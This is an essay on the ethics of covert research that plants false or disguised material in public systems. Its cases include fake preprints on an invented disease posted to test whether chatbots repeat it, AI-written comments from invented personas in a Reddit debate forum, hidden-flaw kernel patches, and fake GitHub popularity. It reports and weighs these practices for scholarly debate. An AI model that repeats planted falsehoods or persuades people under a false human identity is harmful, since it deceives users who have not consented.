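# The ethics of planting deceptive content in public information systems to study AI

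## What these experiments are and which research rules they meet

Some researchers study AI by putting false or disguised material into public information systems. For example, they have posted papers about a nonexistent disease and joined online debates through accounts whose comments came from a language model. Such work can show how AI systems behave outside the laboratory, but it can also mislead people who never agreed to take part and leave false material where others look for reliable information. Researchers and the communities concerned disagree about whether the practice is permissible.

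Each of these systems is a *shared information commons*, a public body of information that many people build, rely on and maintain. Examples include discussion forums and encyclopedias, as well as preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review, and open-source software projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to change. A commons depends largely on trust because strangers can contribute, and the people who check contributions, many of them volunteers, cannot investigate everyone's identity or motives. *Planted content* is false, flawed or disguised material that researchers put into a commons as part of a study.

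AI researchers have a particular interest in these places because language models draw on them and add to them. Developers train models on text from the web, including forum threads and scientific papers. Many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer, so a page posted last week can affect what a user reads today. People add model output to these places when they post it as comments, articles or code. A researcher may therefore want to know whether a false claim in an archive will reappear in a chatbot's answers, or whether AI-written arguments change people's minds.

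A laboratory can answer such questions only in part. *Experiments*, an introductory article in the research ethics library of the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees, describes experiments as simulations of reality in an artificial setting and cautions against applying their results to dissimilar conditions. A paid volunteer reading an argument on a survey page is in a different situation from a forum member defending an opinion in front of other members. Some researchers try to avoid this problem with a *covert field experiment*, an experiment in a real setting whose subjects do not know it is taking place.

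Many of these experiments are also *social challenge studies*, a term Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) use in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* for social studies that deliberately expose people or systems to something harmful in order to study it. The name comes from medical challenge trials, in which researchers infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or a drug. Those volunteers have agreed to be infected, and researchers monitor them to keep the pathogen from spreading to anyone else. Sen and colleagues observe that social challenge studies typically proceed with less control and fewer clear ethical guidelines.

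### Documents, personas and code

Researchers have planted content in three forms. The simplest is a document on a website or in an archive, where human readers, search engines and companies that collect training text can all find it. In the main case, researchers invented a disease called "bixonimania" and posted fake papers about it to a preprint server to see whether chatbots would describe the disease to users as real.

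In the r/ChangeMyView study, University of Zurich researchers used personas, which are invented identities behind accounts, to post AI-written comments in a Reddit forum whose members invite others to argue them out of their opinions. The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive the comments were to people who believed they were talking to another person.

People contribute code to a software project by submitting a patch, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before accepting. In the "hypocrite commits" study, researchers from the University of Minnesota submitted patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, that looked helpful but contained hidden flaws, to test whether reviewers would catch them. (A commit is a recorded change to a project's code.) The study was not about AI, but it belongs with the other experiments because it is the standard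 precedent for them, and Sen and colleagues, among others, discuss it alongside the Reddit study.

The form of the planted content largely determines who encounters it. Researchers use a fake persona to interact with specific people, and a software patch goes first to a small group of reviewers. A document isn't aimed at any specific reader, so its readers are hard to count and even harder to contact afterwards.

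### The Belmont principles and the ethics board

People arguing over these cases mostly use terms from the rules for research on people. In the United States, those rules draw heavily on the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the full text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission had in mind the Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed the course of untreated syphilis in poor Black men and deprived them of effective treatment to avoid interrupting the project.

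The commission set out three principles, each with a practical requirement. *Respect for persons* means treating people as capable of making their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to. It requires *informed consent*, a person's agreement to take part in research after learning what it involves. *Beneficence* means avoiding harm and trying to do good, and it requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits. *Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, so it applies to how researchers choose subjects.

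Each principle applies to planted content to some extent, but none settles whether planting it is ethical. The commission considered it disrespectful to withhold information that a person needs for a considered judgment, but only "when there are no compelling reasons to do so." Defenders of covert experiments can argue that they have such reasons. On justice, the commission warned against choosing people because they are easily available rather than for reasons connected with the problem under study. Members of an open forum are among the most easily available subjects, but a researcher who studies online persuasion has an obvious reason to look for subjects where people argue online.

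The Belmont Report sets no policy on "social experimentation." In a footnote, the commission left the subject to a successor body because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research. The footnote does not define the term. A study of how individuals respond to persuasive comments looks like ordinary behavioral research, which the report covers, but a test of how a whole community copes with false material is arguably closer to what the commission set aside.

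An *ethics board* applies principles like these to particular studies. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB; elsewhere it is often called a research ethics committee. According to Sen and colleagues, before a study recruits anyone, the board usually checks that the risks are as low as possible and that the remaining ones are reasonable given the likely benefits. It also checks whether an ordinary person could understand the consent materials. Such boards are far more common in North America than in much of the rest of the world, so researchers elsewhere may have no equivalent body to ask.

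### Who counts as a human subject

The binding US regulation is the Common Rule, which many federal agencies share. It covers research on human subjects that a participating agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It may not cover chatbot research that a company funds itself, or research at a foreign university such as Zurich, unless the work has federal support or is federally regulated.

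Even for research within its reach, a great deal depends on one definition. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator conducting research does one of two things:

- obtains information (or biological samples) through intervention or interaction with the individual, and then uses, studies or analyzes it; or
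- obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates private information, or samples, from which the individual is identifiable.

*Intervention* includes manipulating a person's environment for research, and *interaction* includes communicating with the person. *Private information* covers behavior in settings where people can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded, and information, such as a medical record, that they can reasonably expect will not be made public.

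Experiments that use personas fit this definition most clearly. Researchers who reply to a forum member and analyze the response have interacted with that person, so the member is a human subject even though the exchange is public. If they had only read old public threads, the definition would probably not apply, because they would not have interacted with anyone and the posts are not private.

Researchers who post a fake paper and then question a chatbot obtain information about the chatbot, which is not a living individual. On that reading of the rules, the study has no human subjects, even if many people find the paper and believe it. Those readers are *bystanders*, people who are affected by a study but don't count as its subjects.

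Experiments that plant deceptive code are harder to classify. The researchers interact with maintainers by corresponding with them, but they can argue that they are studying the review process rather than the people who carry it out. Whether that argument works depends on how strictly one reads the words "about whom."

If a study is classified as having no human subjects, the Common Rule and its consent requirements do not apply to it. This is somewhat perverse, because planted documents may receive the least review even though researchers have the least control over who sees them.

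### Minimal risk, deception and debriefing

For studies that do have human subjects, much depends on whether the risk is *minimal*. HHS defines risk as minimal when the likelihood and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. This standard is hard to apply online. Forum members already encounter liars, trolls and automated accounts, so a researcher can argue that one more disguised commenter adds no unusual risk. A critic can answer that manipulation is not harmless just because it is common. The definition also covers only harm and discomfort, so it leaves out the objection some people have to being used in an experiment at all, even if it does not injure them.

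*Deception* means leading subjects to believe something false. The Belmont Report addresses the milder practice of withholding information, which it calls "incomplete disclosure." Under the report, this is justified only if it is truly necessary to the research, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling subjects afterwards, where appropriate, and for sharing the results with them. Researchers must also answer direct questions about the study truthfully, and they should distinguish cases where disclosure would ruin the research from cases where it would only be inconvenient.

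A covert persona has trouble meeting these terms. If a forum member asks whether an account belongs to a real person, an honest answer may end the experiment. The more basic problem is that the commission had in mind people who have agreed to take part in research and lack only some of the details, whereas the subjects of a covert field experiment do not know they are in a study. Even the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who wrongly believed that they were giving another person electric shocks, knew they were taking part in a study. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' article describes those experiments as a standard example of ethically problematic research.

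*Debriefing* is the usual remedy. Researchers tell subjects afterwards what they did and why, and usually let them withdraw their data. In a laboratory this takes a short conversation. Sen and colleagues note that online debriefing has practical limits when a study is large or its participants are anonymous. A message to everyone who replied to a planted comment will not reach people who only read the thread.

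### When a board may waive consent

Covert studies of human subjects can still be lawful, because a board may grant a *consent waiver*, which is permission to run a study without informed consent. Section 46.116(f) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires the board to find and document five things:

1. The research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
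3. If the research uses identifiable private information or identifiable biological samples, the researchers could not practicably do the work without having them in identifiable form.
4. The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further relevant information after they have taken part.

Older papers list four conditions, as do some recent ones that cite the older text, including the paper by Sen and colleagues. The revised Common Rule, which took effect in July 2018 and became generally binding in January 2019, added the condition on identifiable information. The condition may make little difference to a study that uses only public posts, since those are not private information.

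The condition on rights and welfare is the hardest of the five to interpret. If people have a right not to be studied without their consent, then every waiver of consent infringes that right and no study could qualify. The condition makes sense only if it refers to other rights, such as privacy, or if the right to refuse is not absolute, and the regulation does not specify which.

The list's omissions are equally relevant to a commons. All five conditions concern the research or its subjects, not bystanders, and none requires *gatekeeper permission*, meaning agreement from the people who run a community, such as moderators or maintainers. A board could therefore find all five conditions met before a forum's moderators had heard of the study.

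These rules may soon loosen. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS announced that it was considering revising the Common Rule to, among other things, expand the exemptions for certain low-risk research. The journalist Avi Blizovsky (2026) noted in *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Research on Human Beings*, a Hebrew-language article from October, that HHS had not yet provided the full wording of the new exemptions. It is too early to tell whether they would cover any experiment with planted content.

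### Where the disagreement lies

An experiment that complies with the regulations may still be unethical, and people who have considered these cases take four main positions. Some defend covert experiments in live public systems, arguing that dishonest actors already exploit those systems and only a realistic test can show how well the systems withstand this. Others insist that people must agree before anyone experiments on them, however valuable the results might be. A third group objects that exploiting a community's trust wrongs the community, even if no individual member is harmed. A fourth would allow the experiments under strict conditions, with independent review beforehand and a workable plan for removing whatever the researchers planted.

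Five questions divide them:

- Did the subjects need to consent, and could moderators or maintainers agree on their behalf?
- Which harms count, and do they include harms to bystanders?
- Do researchers have a *cleanup duty*, an obligation to remove or correct planted content and its later copies at their own expense, and is it possible to fulfill?
- Could researchers learn the same things without planting anything in a live system?
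- Who should review this research, given that an ethics board may conclude that it involves no human subjects?

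## The case for running covert experiments in live public systems

Researchers who defend covert experiments usually start by arguing that disclosure can distort what a study measures. People who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual, so their behavior can misrepresent how often a trick works on people who don't expect one. Social scientists say a study has *ecological validity* when its results carry over to the real setting, and the Zurich researchers defended their Reddit experiment partly on this ground.

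Computer security researchers studying phishing made this argument well before the Reddit experiment. In phishing, a fraudster poses as a bank or another trusted party to obtain passwords or money. Jakobsson, Finn and Johnson (2008), in *Why and how to perform fraud experiments*, argued that fighting fraud effectively starts with measuring how and when people fall for it. They considered surveys, laboratory experiments and "naturalistic" experiments, in which people face something close to a real attack. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, described ethics and accuracy as "contradictory forces." In their view, an ethical experiment must not put participants at any risk, but the precautions that remove the risk may also make the experiment look less like a real attack.

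The argument for covert experiments has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People behave differently when they know that researchers are studying them.
2. Hostile actors already manipulate people in public systems, where nobody is measuring the effects.
3. The people who defend those systems need to know how well the manipulation works.
4. A carefully limited study adds little harm.
5. Some covert studies are therefore justified.

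The claims about how people behave and what hostile actors do are empirical. The claim that defenders need measurements is also empirical, if it means that the results would change what they do. The claim about harm is only partly empirical, because it also depends on whether being deceived counts as a harm in itself. The case depends most on this claim, since hardly anyone would accept a covert study that seriously injured people, however realistic and useful it was.

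Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a large benefit and a small harm can make up for the lack of consent, which is a moral claim that no experiment can establish. Herrera (2001), in *Ethics, Deception, and 'Those Milgram Experiments'*, points out that trading risks against benefits makes sense only if subjects and society get something they could not get without the deception. Defenders therefore need to show that an open study's lack of realism would make its results too inaccurate to be useful.

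Covert experiments in live public systems have a well-established precedent in research on discrimination. Without employers' consent, researchers send them applications from invented people who differ in some characteristic, such as sex, and compare how the employers treat them. The "Informed consent" section of *Bit by Bit*, sociologist Matthew Salganik's textbook on digital social research, cites a count of at least 117 such studies in 17 countries and notes that dozens of IRBs have accepted the practice. Researchers in the field justify it with four features taken together: employers suffer little harm, society gains a reliable measure of discrimination, other methods of measuring it are weak, and the deception doesn't strongly violate the norms of a setting where employers already expect some applicants to mislead them.

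Defenders can also argue that if outsiders never experiment on live systems, much of the knowledge of what influences people online will stay with platform companies and manipulators. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms routinely run large experiments on their users, typically without disclosing them, while independent researchers have little capacity to gather causal evidence of their own.

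### Fake popularity on GitHub

Two covert studies from 2026 show how careful researchers make this case. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) investigated whether someone could get developers to adopt malicious software by making it look popular. They studied human developers rather than AI systems, but they note that AI coding tools now choose and install software with little human oversight. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, users can "star" a project, which works like a "like" on social media, and many developers treat stars as a sign of quality. Vendors sell fake stars, and Shen and Sood cite research by Hao He and colleagues, who found millions of them on the site between 2019 and 2024.

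For their first experiment, the researchers identified 622 new packages (reusable pieces of software) in the programming language Python and chose 100 at random. In May 2023 they asked people they knew to star all 100, and they also bought 50 stars each for 25 of them from a vendor. By the end of the treatment, the median package that received only the acquaintances' stars had 19 more stars than the median untreated package, and the median package that also received purchased stars had 69 more. Neither group's downloads differed detectably from those of the untreated packages, either a month later or at four checks after that.

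In June 2023 they manipulated download counts instead. They wrote a script that downloaded each of 4,814 randomly chosen packages 100 times and left another 19,102 alone. The script raised the median count from about 20 to about 100, but other people did not go on to download the treated packages more often.

Shen and Sood kept the manipulation small. In the first experiment, they chose new, little-known packages and added too few stars to put them on GitHub's list of trending projects. They did not alter any code or expose anyone to malicious software, and Colorado State University's IRB reviewed the study. They argue that the question "cannot be answered without in situ experimentation on real platforms" and that seeking consent beforehand would have destroyed the study's ecological validity. The first claim is hard to reconcile with their suggestions for future work, some of which involve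 no live manipulation.

They also concede that they used package maintainers as experimental units without permission, and that finding no effect does not remove this concern. Their discussion of ethics does not mention debriefing. The argument from realism does not rule out debriefing, because telling maintainers after the final measurement would not have changed the results.

The researchers also leave some possible harms out of their account. They paid a vendor for about 1,250 fake stars, which gave a little money to the trade they were studying. They also recommend that GitHub flag or freeze projects that engage in coordinated manipulation. Under such a policy, GitHub could have penalized a maintainer in the treatment group for stars that someone else had bought.

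More generally, the study's restraint limited what it could show. Shen and Sood acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect at the scale of commercial campaigns, which add more stars and keep adding them. Even in the larger download experiment, they could reliably detect an effect on average downloads only if it was at least about 83 percent of the average, though their comparison of medians was more sensitive. A larger intervention would have given defenders more information about real attacks, but it would also have misled more people. Careful researchers will therefore tend to accept less useful measurements to limit harm.

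### Awards from people and bots on Reddit

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, studied whether encouragement from a bot affects people differently from encouragement from a person. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they gave Reddit users awards, badges that cost about a dollar each and appear below a post or comment. Some awards came from accounts that looked like ordinary users, and others came from an account that called itself a bot. A short private message gave one of four reasons for the award: the recipient's clear logic, emotional tone or moral integrity, or a lottery win. With a group that received nothing, this made nine conditions, and the 2,442 posts and comments were divided almost evenly among them.

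The awards did not lead people to write more, and recipients of a lottery award from the bot wrote less over the next 12 hours than people who had received nothing. That second result is tentative because the researchers made many comparisons and did not correct for this. Still, even a small gift may have discouraged some recipients, which is a reason for caution about the claim that a study will do little harm.

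Although the experiment was simple, Oda and colleagues took several precautions. They avoided forums about politics, mental health and self-help, and screened out posts on sensitive subjects with a word filter and then GPT-4. They considered having GPT-4 write public comments to accompany the awards, but decided against it because the results were generic and might have annoyed people. The London School of Economics gave the study ethical approval. The researchers also chose not to collect more data because they thought doing so would be ethically problematic when the awards did not seem to benefit anyone.

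The researchers say they did not seek consent because the experiment relied on realistic interventions. They call the deception mild. It had two parts: the "human" accounts ran on the same automated procedure as the bot, and the praise had nothing to do with what the recipient had written. For someone who ignored the badge, "mild" seems fair. However, many recipients replied privately, usually to say thanks, and did so significantly more often when the award seemed to come from a person. Those users were thanking a stranger for a compliment assigned at random, and the researchers downloaded their replies as data.

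The researchers rejected individual debriefing as "unviable" because Reddit users see so much content that they would be unlikely to remember the award. Instead, they planned to publish a Reddit post that would describe the experiment, list the accounts and link to the paper. Their reason is weak for people who wrote back, since those people had clearly noticed the award and the researchers could already message them privately. Some studies have a better reason not to debrief. Salganik mentions that researchers debate whether debriefing is appropriate when it could itself harm participants, as it might if people learned that they had fallen for a fake scam. But learning that a compliment was random seems unlikely to do much harm.

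Reddit had stopped letting outside applications give awards automatically, so the researchers used software that controls a web browser and clicks through the site as a person would. Six months into the experiment, two of the "human" accounts were shadow-banned, which hid their activity from other users. Anyone who defends the study by saying that disguised automation is normal on Reddit has to explain why the company was trying to keep it out.

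### The argument that hostile actors do it anyway

The most common defense of such experiments is that the people affected already face the same treatment from others. Shen and Sood bought 1,250 GitHub stars, a tiny fraction of the millions that others have faked, which is a good reason to think their study did little to make star counts less reliable overall. But it could still have harmed particular people, because a developer who picks a bad package due to a fake star is no better off when fake stars are common.

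Bioethicists have examined a similar argument in debating whether the daily-life standard of minimal risk suits medical research on children, who cannot give informed consent. The analogy is imperfect, because parents can decide for a child and nobody has that role for the members of a forum. But both cases raise the question of why the risks people already face should justify imposing another. Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, considers the answer that research risks replace everyday ones. A child having blood drawn is not on the playground at that moment, so the total risk stays about the same. Binik objects that this holds only when the risk ends with the procedure. If a child takes an experimental drug and then goes cycling, the two risks add up.

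Planted content usually adds to the existing risk. Fraudsters do not buy fewer stars because researchers have bought some. A 2008 spam experiment is a rare exception. CIO's *Economies of Scale in the Spam Business* describes how researchers intercepted some of the instructions on a criminal network of hijacked computers and replaced the spammers' links with their own. People who clicked reached an imitation of the spammers' online pharmacy or installed a harmless file. Without the study, the same people might have lost money or infected their computers. Because criminals were already sending the messages, this study added little harm and probably prevented some.

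Another answer is that people accept everyday risks, but some common harms, such as bullying and abuse, are unacceptable and persist because society has failed to eliminate them. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* points out that the everyday-risk standard, taken literally, would seem to let researchers expose children in war-torn areas to enormous risks, and that South Africa's Medical Research Council avoids this by referring to daily life "in a stable society." Without a similar limit, researchers would have the most freedom to deceive people in the forums that bots had already damaged most.

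Binik defends the daily-life standard on narrower grounds. The bioethicist David Wendler objected that people tolerate everyday risks partly because they misjudge them, so their tolerance doesn't justify anything. Binik replies that people reasonably accept these risks for the sake of activities they value, such as traveling or going out in public. On that view, a forum member may accept rude or mistaken replies for the sake of open debate. The same reasoning doesn't cover fake accounts, which are not part of what makes the forum worthwhile and which moderators try to remove.

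A more sophisticated defense appeals to what people expect. Benham (2008), in *The Ubiquity of Deception and the Ethics of Deceptive Research*, argues that the prevalence of deception matters to research ethics mainly because it draws attention to the different kinds of deception and the relationships in which they occur. This argument supports the GitHub study more than the Reddit one. As Shen and Sood observe, many developers know that stars are for sale and have reason to discount them. On Reddit, people replied more often to accounts that looked human, which suggests that they still trusted such accounts to be human and that the researchers were relying on that trust.

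The defenders' best reply is to use prevalence as evidence that a study is worth doing instead of as evidence that it is harmless. The more common an abuse is, the more people will benefit if someone learns how to counter it. Researchers would then have to show that the harm is small by pointing to their own safeguards, such as how much deceptive content they plant and which topics they choose. Prevalence also reduces the risk that a study will teach attackers something new. The phishing researcher Markus Jakobsson told the Australian technology publication ARN that criminals began using a type of attack on a large scale a few months after he had tested it and reported the results to eBay. He was "terrified" that he had caused it, until he learned that the attack had already been occurring on a smaller scale.

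I think this reply succeeds for some studies, but it leaves researchers with more to prove.

The results must be useful enough to someone who can act on them. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) treats a study's value as necessary but not sufficient to justify deception, and would rule out any study that significantly harmed bystanders. Several of the changes Shen and Sood recommend to GitHub, such as showing the age of the accounts that starred a project, would have made sense whatever the experiment had found.

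Realism also creates an ethical problem. Jakobsson and colleagues acknowledged that a fraud study identical to reality would itself be an attempt at fraud. Researchers can sometimes avoid this by keeping the deception but removing the harm, as the spam researchers did when they replaced the criminals' malware with a harmless file. That is much harder in a study of covert persuasion, because critics object to the same act the researchers want to measure, which is trying to change someone's mind under a false identity.

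## The case that people must agree before they are experimented on

Some critics think that experimenting on people without asking wrongs them, even if nobody suffers and the results are useful. They therefore reject the defense of covert experiments, which depends on weighing harms against benefits.

### Wronging people without harming them

Someone who spies on a neighbor through a keyhole wrongs the neighbor, even if the neighbor never finds out. The philosopher Sissela Bok uses this example in her book *Lying* and adds that such prying is not "less intrusive for being done in the interests of research." Brian Schrag's commentary on *Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, a discussion of three deceptive psychology experiments, draws on Bok to separate harming people from wronging them. Researchers harm people when they leave them worse off, for example by distressing them, and wrong people when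 they violate a moral principle in dealing with them, even if this causes no distress. Schrag complains that US research rules blur this distinction and so encourage researchers to assume that debriefing can put everything right, when it may relieve distress but cannot undo the manipulation.

In *Human Use of Human Subjects* (1967), the psychologist Herbert Kelman observed that deception had become almost standard in experiments in his own field, social psychology. He worried about its harmful effects, but also about deception itself and the way of using human beings that it implies. Still, in a passage that *Deception in Experiments* quotes, he conceded that many significant problems "probably cannot be investigated without the use of deception," at least with the methods of the time, and he did not call for a ban.

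Kelman (1982), in *Ethical Issues in Different Social Science Methods*, later explained how a researcher can violate someone's rights without harming them. In his view, rights exist so that people's well-being depends less on other people's calculations of what is best for them or for society. A right to refuse would give little protection if researchers could ignore it whenever they expected no harm. Once society recognizes such a right, he argued, "there is no need to prove that its violation causes measurable harm." Kelman still thought an important experiment might justify some deception, provided that researchers weighed the long-term harm to society as well as the harm to the person they deceived.

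Diana Baumrind, another psychologist, was stricter. In a paper written for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects and published in its *Appendix to Belmont Report* (1978), she called research on people without their knowledge and informed consent "unethical under all circumstances." Her reasoning was rule-utilitarian, meaning that she judged a rule by how well things go when people generally follow it, and did not rest on the idea that lying is wrong in itself. She argued that honesty makes social life predictable, as cause and effect makes the physical world predictable. If turning a doorknob might open the door, fire a gun or release a stream of lemonade, nobody could plan anything, and people who cannot rely on what others tell them face a similar problem.

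On this view, researchers may not make an exception to the consent rule because they feel sure their study is worthwhile. Baumrind compared them to a witness who lies in court to save a defendant the witness believes is innocent. To justify the lie, the witness would have to let every other confident witness lie too. She also thought researchers had misapplied the comparison of risks and benefits. In medicine, the patient who bears the risk of a treatment also stands to gain from it, but in most research the subject bears the risk and other people gain. She argued that only the subject may agree to that trade.

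Baumrind's rule-utilitarianism does not fully support the words "under all circumstances." It favors whichever rule works best, and a rule with a few narrow exceptions might work better than one with none. She accepted that deceptive research could in principle be justified if the values of science ranked above integrity, reciprocity and justice, but she did not think they did. Schrag instead uses the Kantian argument that deception treats people solely as means to the researcher's ends. This argument does not depend on how well a rule works, so it leaves less room for exceptions, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks good enough results can justify a small deception.

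### Using people, lying to them and profiling them

Complaints about covert experiments often combine three wrongs. The first is using people without their agreement, which here means changing what they encounter to study how they react. The second is lying to them. Bok defines a lie, according to *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person in order to deceive them. The third is profiling, which means piecing together information about people to infer things they never chose to reveal. Under Kelman's account of privacy, profiling is objectionable because people lose privacy when they cannot determine what they disclose about themselves and where it goes.

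A researcher can commit any one of these wrongs without the others. Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes people on a home gardening forum follow a tip. She posts sound tips under her own name, tosses a coin to decide which will include a photograph, and counts how many people thank her. She hasn't lied or looked anyone up, but the forum's members are in an experiment they never agreed to join.

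Now suppose she recruits members openly, explains the procedure and gets their consent. During the study she tells them that one tip comes from an old gardening manual, although she wrote it herself. They agreed to take part, but she has lied to them. Finally, suppose she runs no experiment and posts nothing. She gives the members' old posts to a language model and asks it to estimate each person's age, income and health. She has profiled them without lying to them or experimenting on them.

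In practice, the wrongs tend to occur together. If the researcher had lied about something that mattered to the volunteers' decision to take part, their consent would have been defective, and she would have used them without their real agreement. Kelman similarly argued that a researcher who withholds relevant information violates informed consent even without saying anything false.

Each of these wrongs needs its own remedy. Labelling a comment as written by a language model removes a lie about its author, but does not give readers a choice about being in an experiment. Deleting the profiles leaves any lies uncorrected. Debriefing corrects a false belief, but too late for anyone to decide whether to take part. Critics of the Reddit experiment objected to the missing consent, the false personas and the profiling, and answering one of these complaints would not have answered them all.

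### Why an expected refusal is a reason to ask

Researchers may not ask for consent because they fear that people who know about an experiment will behave differently and distort the measurements, or because they expect people to say no. An expected refusal is evidence about what those people want, and defenders of consent think it counts against running the study. The condition that a study be impracticable without a consent waiver does not clearly distinguish between these two reasons.

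Schrag makes this point in reply to the psychologist Joan Sieber, who thought deception defensible when it was the only way to get information that subjects would otherwise withhold out of defensiveness, embarrassment, shame or fear of reprisal. Schrag answers that these motives are reasons not to allow the research. People who are ashamed of something or afraid of reprisal have a serious reason to keep it to themselves, and the deception works by getting around that reason.

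The right to refuse also gives subjects most of the power they have over researchers. Kelman (1972) pointed out in *The Rights of the Subject in Social Research* that investigators usually define the situation and know far more about it than their subjects do, but depend on the subjects' cooperation. A volunteer can decline, or walk out if the experiment becomes unpleasant. In a covert experiment, the researcher doesn't need the subjects' cooperation, so they lose that power.

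The arguments above do not answer researchers who worry only that disclosure would spoil the data. In *Informed consent is central to research ethics* (2025), an essay on the Reddit experiment, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott agrees that a realistic version of the study would be very hard to run with consent. He says this shows only that the study is hard to do within the usual ethical principles, not that anyone should do it. Trott would allow deception in some cases, but he puts the burden on researchers to set out the benefits and explain why they outweigh the harms.

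### Why posting in public is not consent

People who post on an open forum know that strangers will read their posts and may argue with them. A researcher could say that these people have therefore accepted whatever follows, including being experimented on.

Kelman thought that people accept some observation by appearing in public, so researchers could watch them without consent as long as they did not hide, misrepresent themselves or intervene. People in public know that others can see them and have already taken whatever precautions they want, but they cannot guard against a false identity they have no reason to suspect. He added that people keep some privacy even in public, which is why there are norms against staring and eavesdropping.

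The sociologist Albert Reiss, who also wrote a paper for the National Commission, was more permissive than Baumrind but drew a similar line. He thought researchers did not need consent to observe what was ordinarily open to many other people, because people whom a researcher simply observes, "without any other intervention," are hardly participants in a project. His line is roughly the same as the Common Rule's, between reading a forum's old threads and writing comments to provoke replies.

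It is less clear whether profiling requires consent. A profiler may use only public posts and never intervene, which seems to satisfy both Kelman's conditions and Reiss's. But Kelman saw a difference between knowing that a passerby might notice you and knowing that a professional might be recording and classifying what you do. A language model widens that difference, since it can read years of someone's posts in moments and connect details from separate conversations. Someone who told one group about an illness and another about a job did not, by doing so, agree to let a researcher put the two together.

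### Companies experiment without asking

The most obvious objection is that people are routinely persuaded and experimented on without their consent. Companies run A/B tests, for example, which show different versions of a page to different users and compare the results. The best-known precedent is a Facebook study that caused an outcry in 2014. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the company covertly manipulated thousands of news feeds to see how positive or negative posts from friends affected users' moods. Facebook said it was important to test the emotional impact of its service, but later admitted it had gone about the study the wrong way.

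Defenders of such tests can argue that Facebook was free to change everyone's feed without permission, and that few people would have called this an experiment. It seems odd to object only when a company changes some feeds and measures the effect, especially since measuring it could reveal that the change makes people miserable.

This is a good objection to Baumrind's rule, which would forbid even trivial comparisons, such as the gardening researcher's test of photographs. It is weaker against Kelman's position, because he was not much troubled by field experiments that stayed within people's ordinary experience, such as varying the clothes of someone collecting signatures for a petition. He was more concerned about researchers who staged dramatic events in front of unsuspecting passersby.

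The objection is much weaker when researchers lie. Kelman acknowledged that everyday life often catches people off guard and leads them to reveal more than they intended, but he thought this raised serious ethical concerns only when someone caused it by deliberately deceptive, coercive or intrusive means. Reading a stranger's argument on a forum is an ordinary experience, but a researcher who invents the stranger's life story deliberately deceives the reader. Advertising is a poor comparison because people who recognize an advertisement know that someone is trying to sell them something.

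The outcry over Facebook also suggests that people accept corporate experiments less readily than the objection assumes. It does not show that most users minded, since the critics Swissinfo mentions were academics, lawyers and politicians. But if people tolerate a practice mainly because they do not know about it, their tolerance is weak evidence that they would agree to it.

### Psychologists deceive volunteers routinely

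Deception is also common in research that ethics boards approve. Schrag cites figures showing that the share of studies using intentional deception rose from 18 percent in 1948 to 47 percent by 1983. According to Herrera, psychologists are quick to assure critics that subjects of "justified" deception face little or no risk. A defender may ask why a harmless lie should be unacceptable on a forum if it is acceptable in a laboratory.

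Deceiving people in a study may be unacceptable even in a laboratory. Clarke, in *Justifying Deception*, describes an apparent dilemma: people cannot give informed consent to a study if researchers have deceived them about an important part of it, so social scientists must either relax the demand for consent or stop deceiving people. Baumrind would stop the deception. A more moderate view is that deception is easier to justify in a laboratory, where volunteers know they are in a study, can leave, and usually hear the truth before they go home. Those safeguards are already weaker online. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* reports that researchers have deceived people in web studies with little or no sign that they ensured full debriefing or let people withdraw their data.

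Baumrind also doubted that researchers could tell which deceptions were harmless. She quoted her former secretary, Paula Lozar, who at 18 had volunteered for a study in which she made up stories about pictures. The interviewer told Lozar she was doing very well, which pleased her. Afterwards a psychologist explained that the praise had nothing to do with her performance, because the study was testing how praise and criticism affected creativity. Lozar already distrusted her own judgment of her abilities, and she found the experience "devastating." She was so ashamed of having been fooled that she told nobody for eight years.

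One recollection cannot show how often this happens, and Lozar trusted the psychologist's expertise in a way that Reddit users do not trust a stranger. Still, her experience is a reason to be less confident that people given Reddit awards at random would not mind learning the truth. Some researchers would treat such distress as a reason not to debrief, but Baumrind concluded that researchers should not lie in the first place.

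### Whether it is enough that people would have agreed

A more careful defense appeals to *hypothetical consent*, the agreement people would have given if asked. If most forum members would be happy to help with research on manipulation, and the only reason not to ask them beforehand is that it would spoil the results, the researcher could claim to be acting as the members would wish.

This is more respectful than ignoring what people want, and researchers could gather evidence for it by describing the experiment to similar people and asking whether they would take part. Schrag rejects that proposal. He argues that people differ in how much they mind an invasion of privacy, so a researcher cannot learn from a survey of others how a particular person would feel. If 90 percent of those surveyed said yes, a researcher who went ahead would still expect to use one person in ten against their wishes,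 without knowing which ones.

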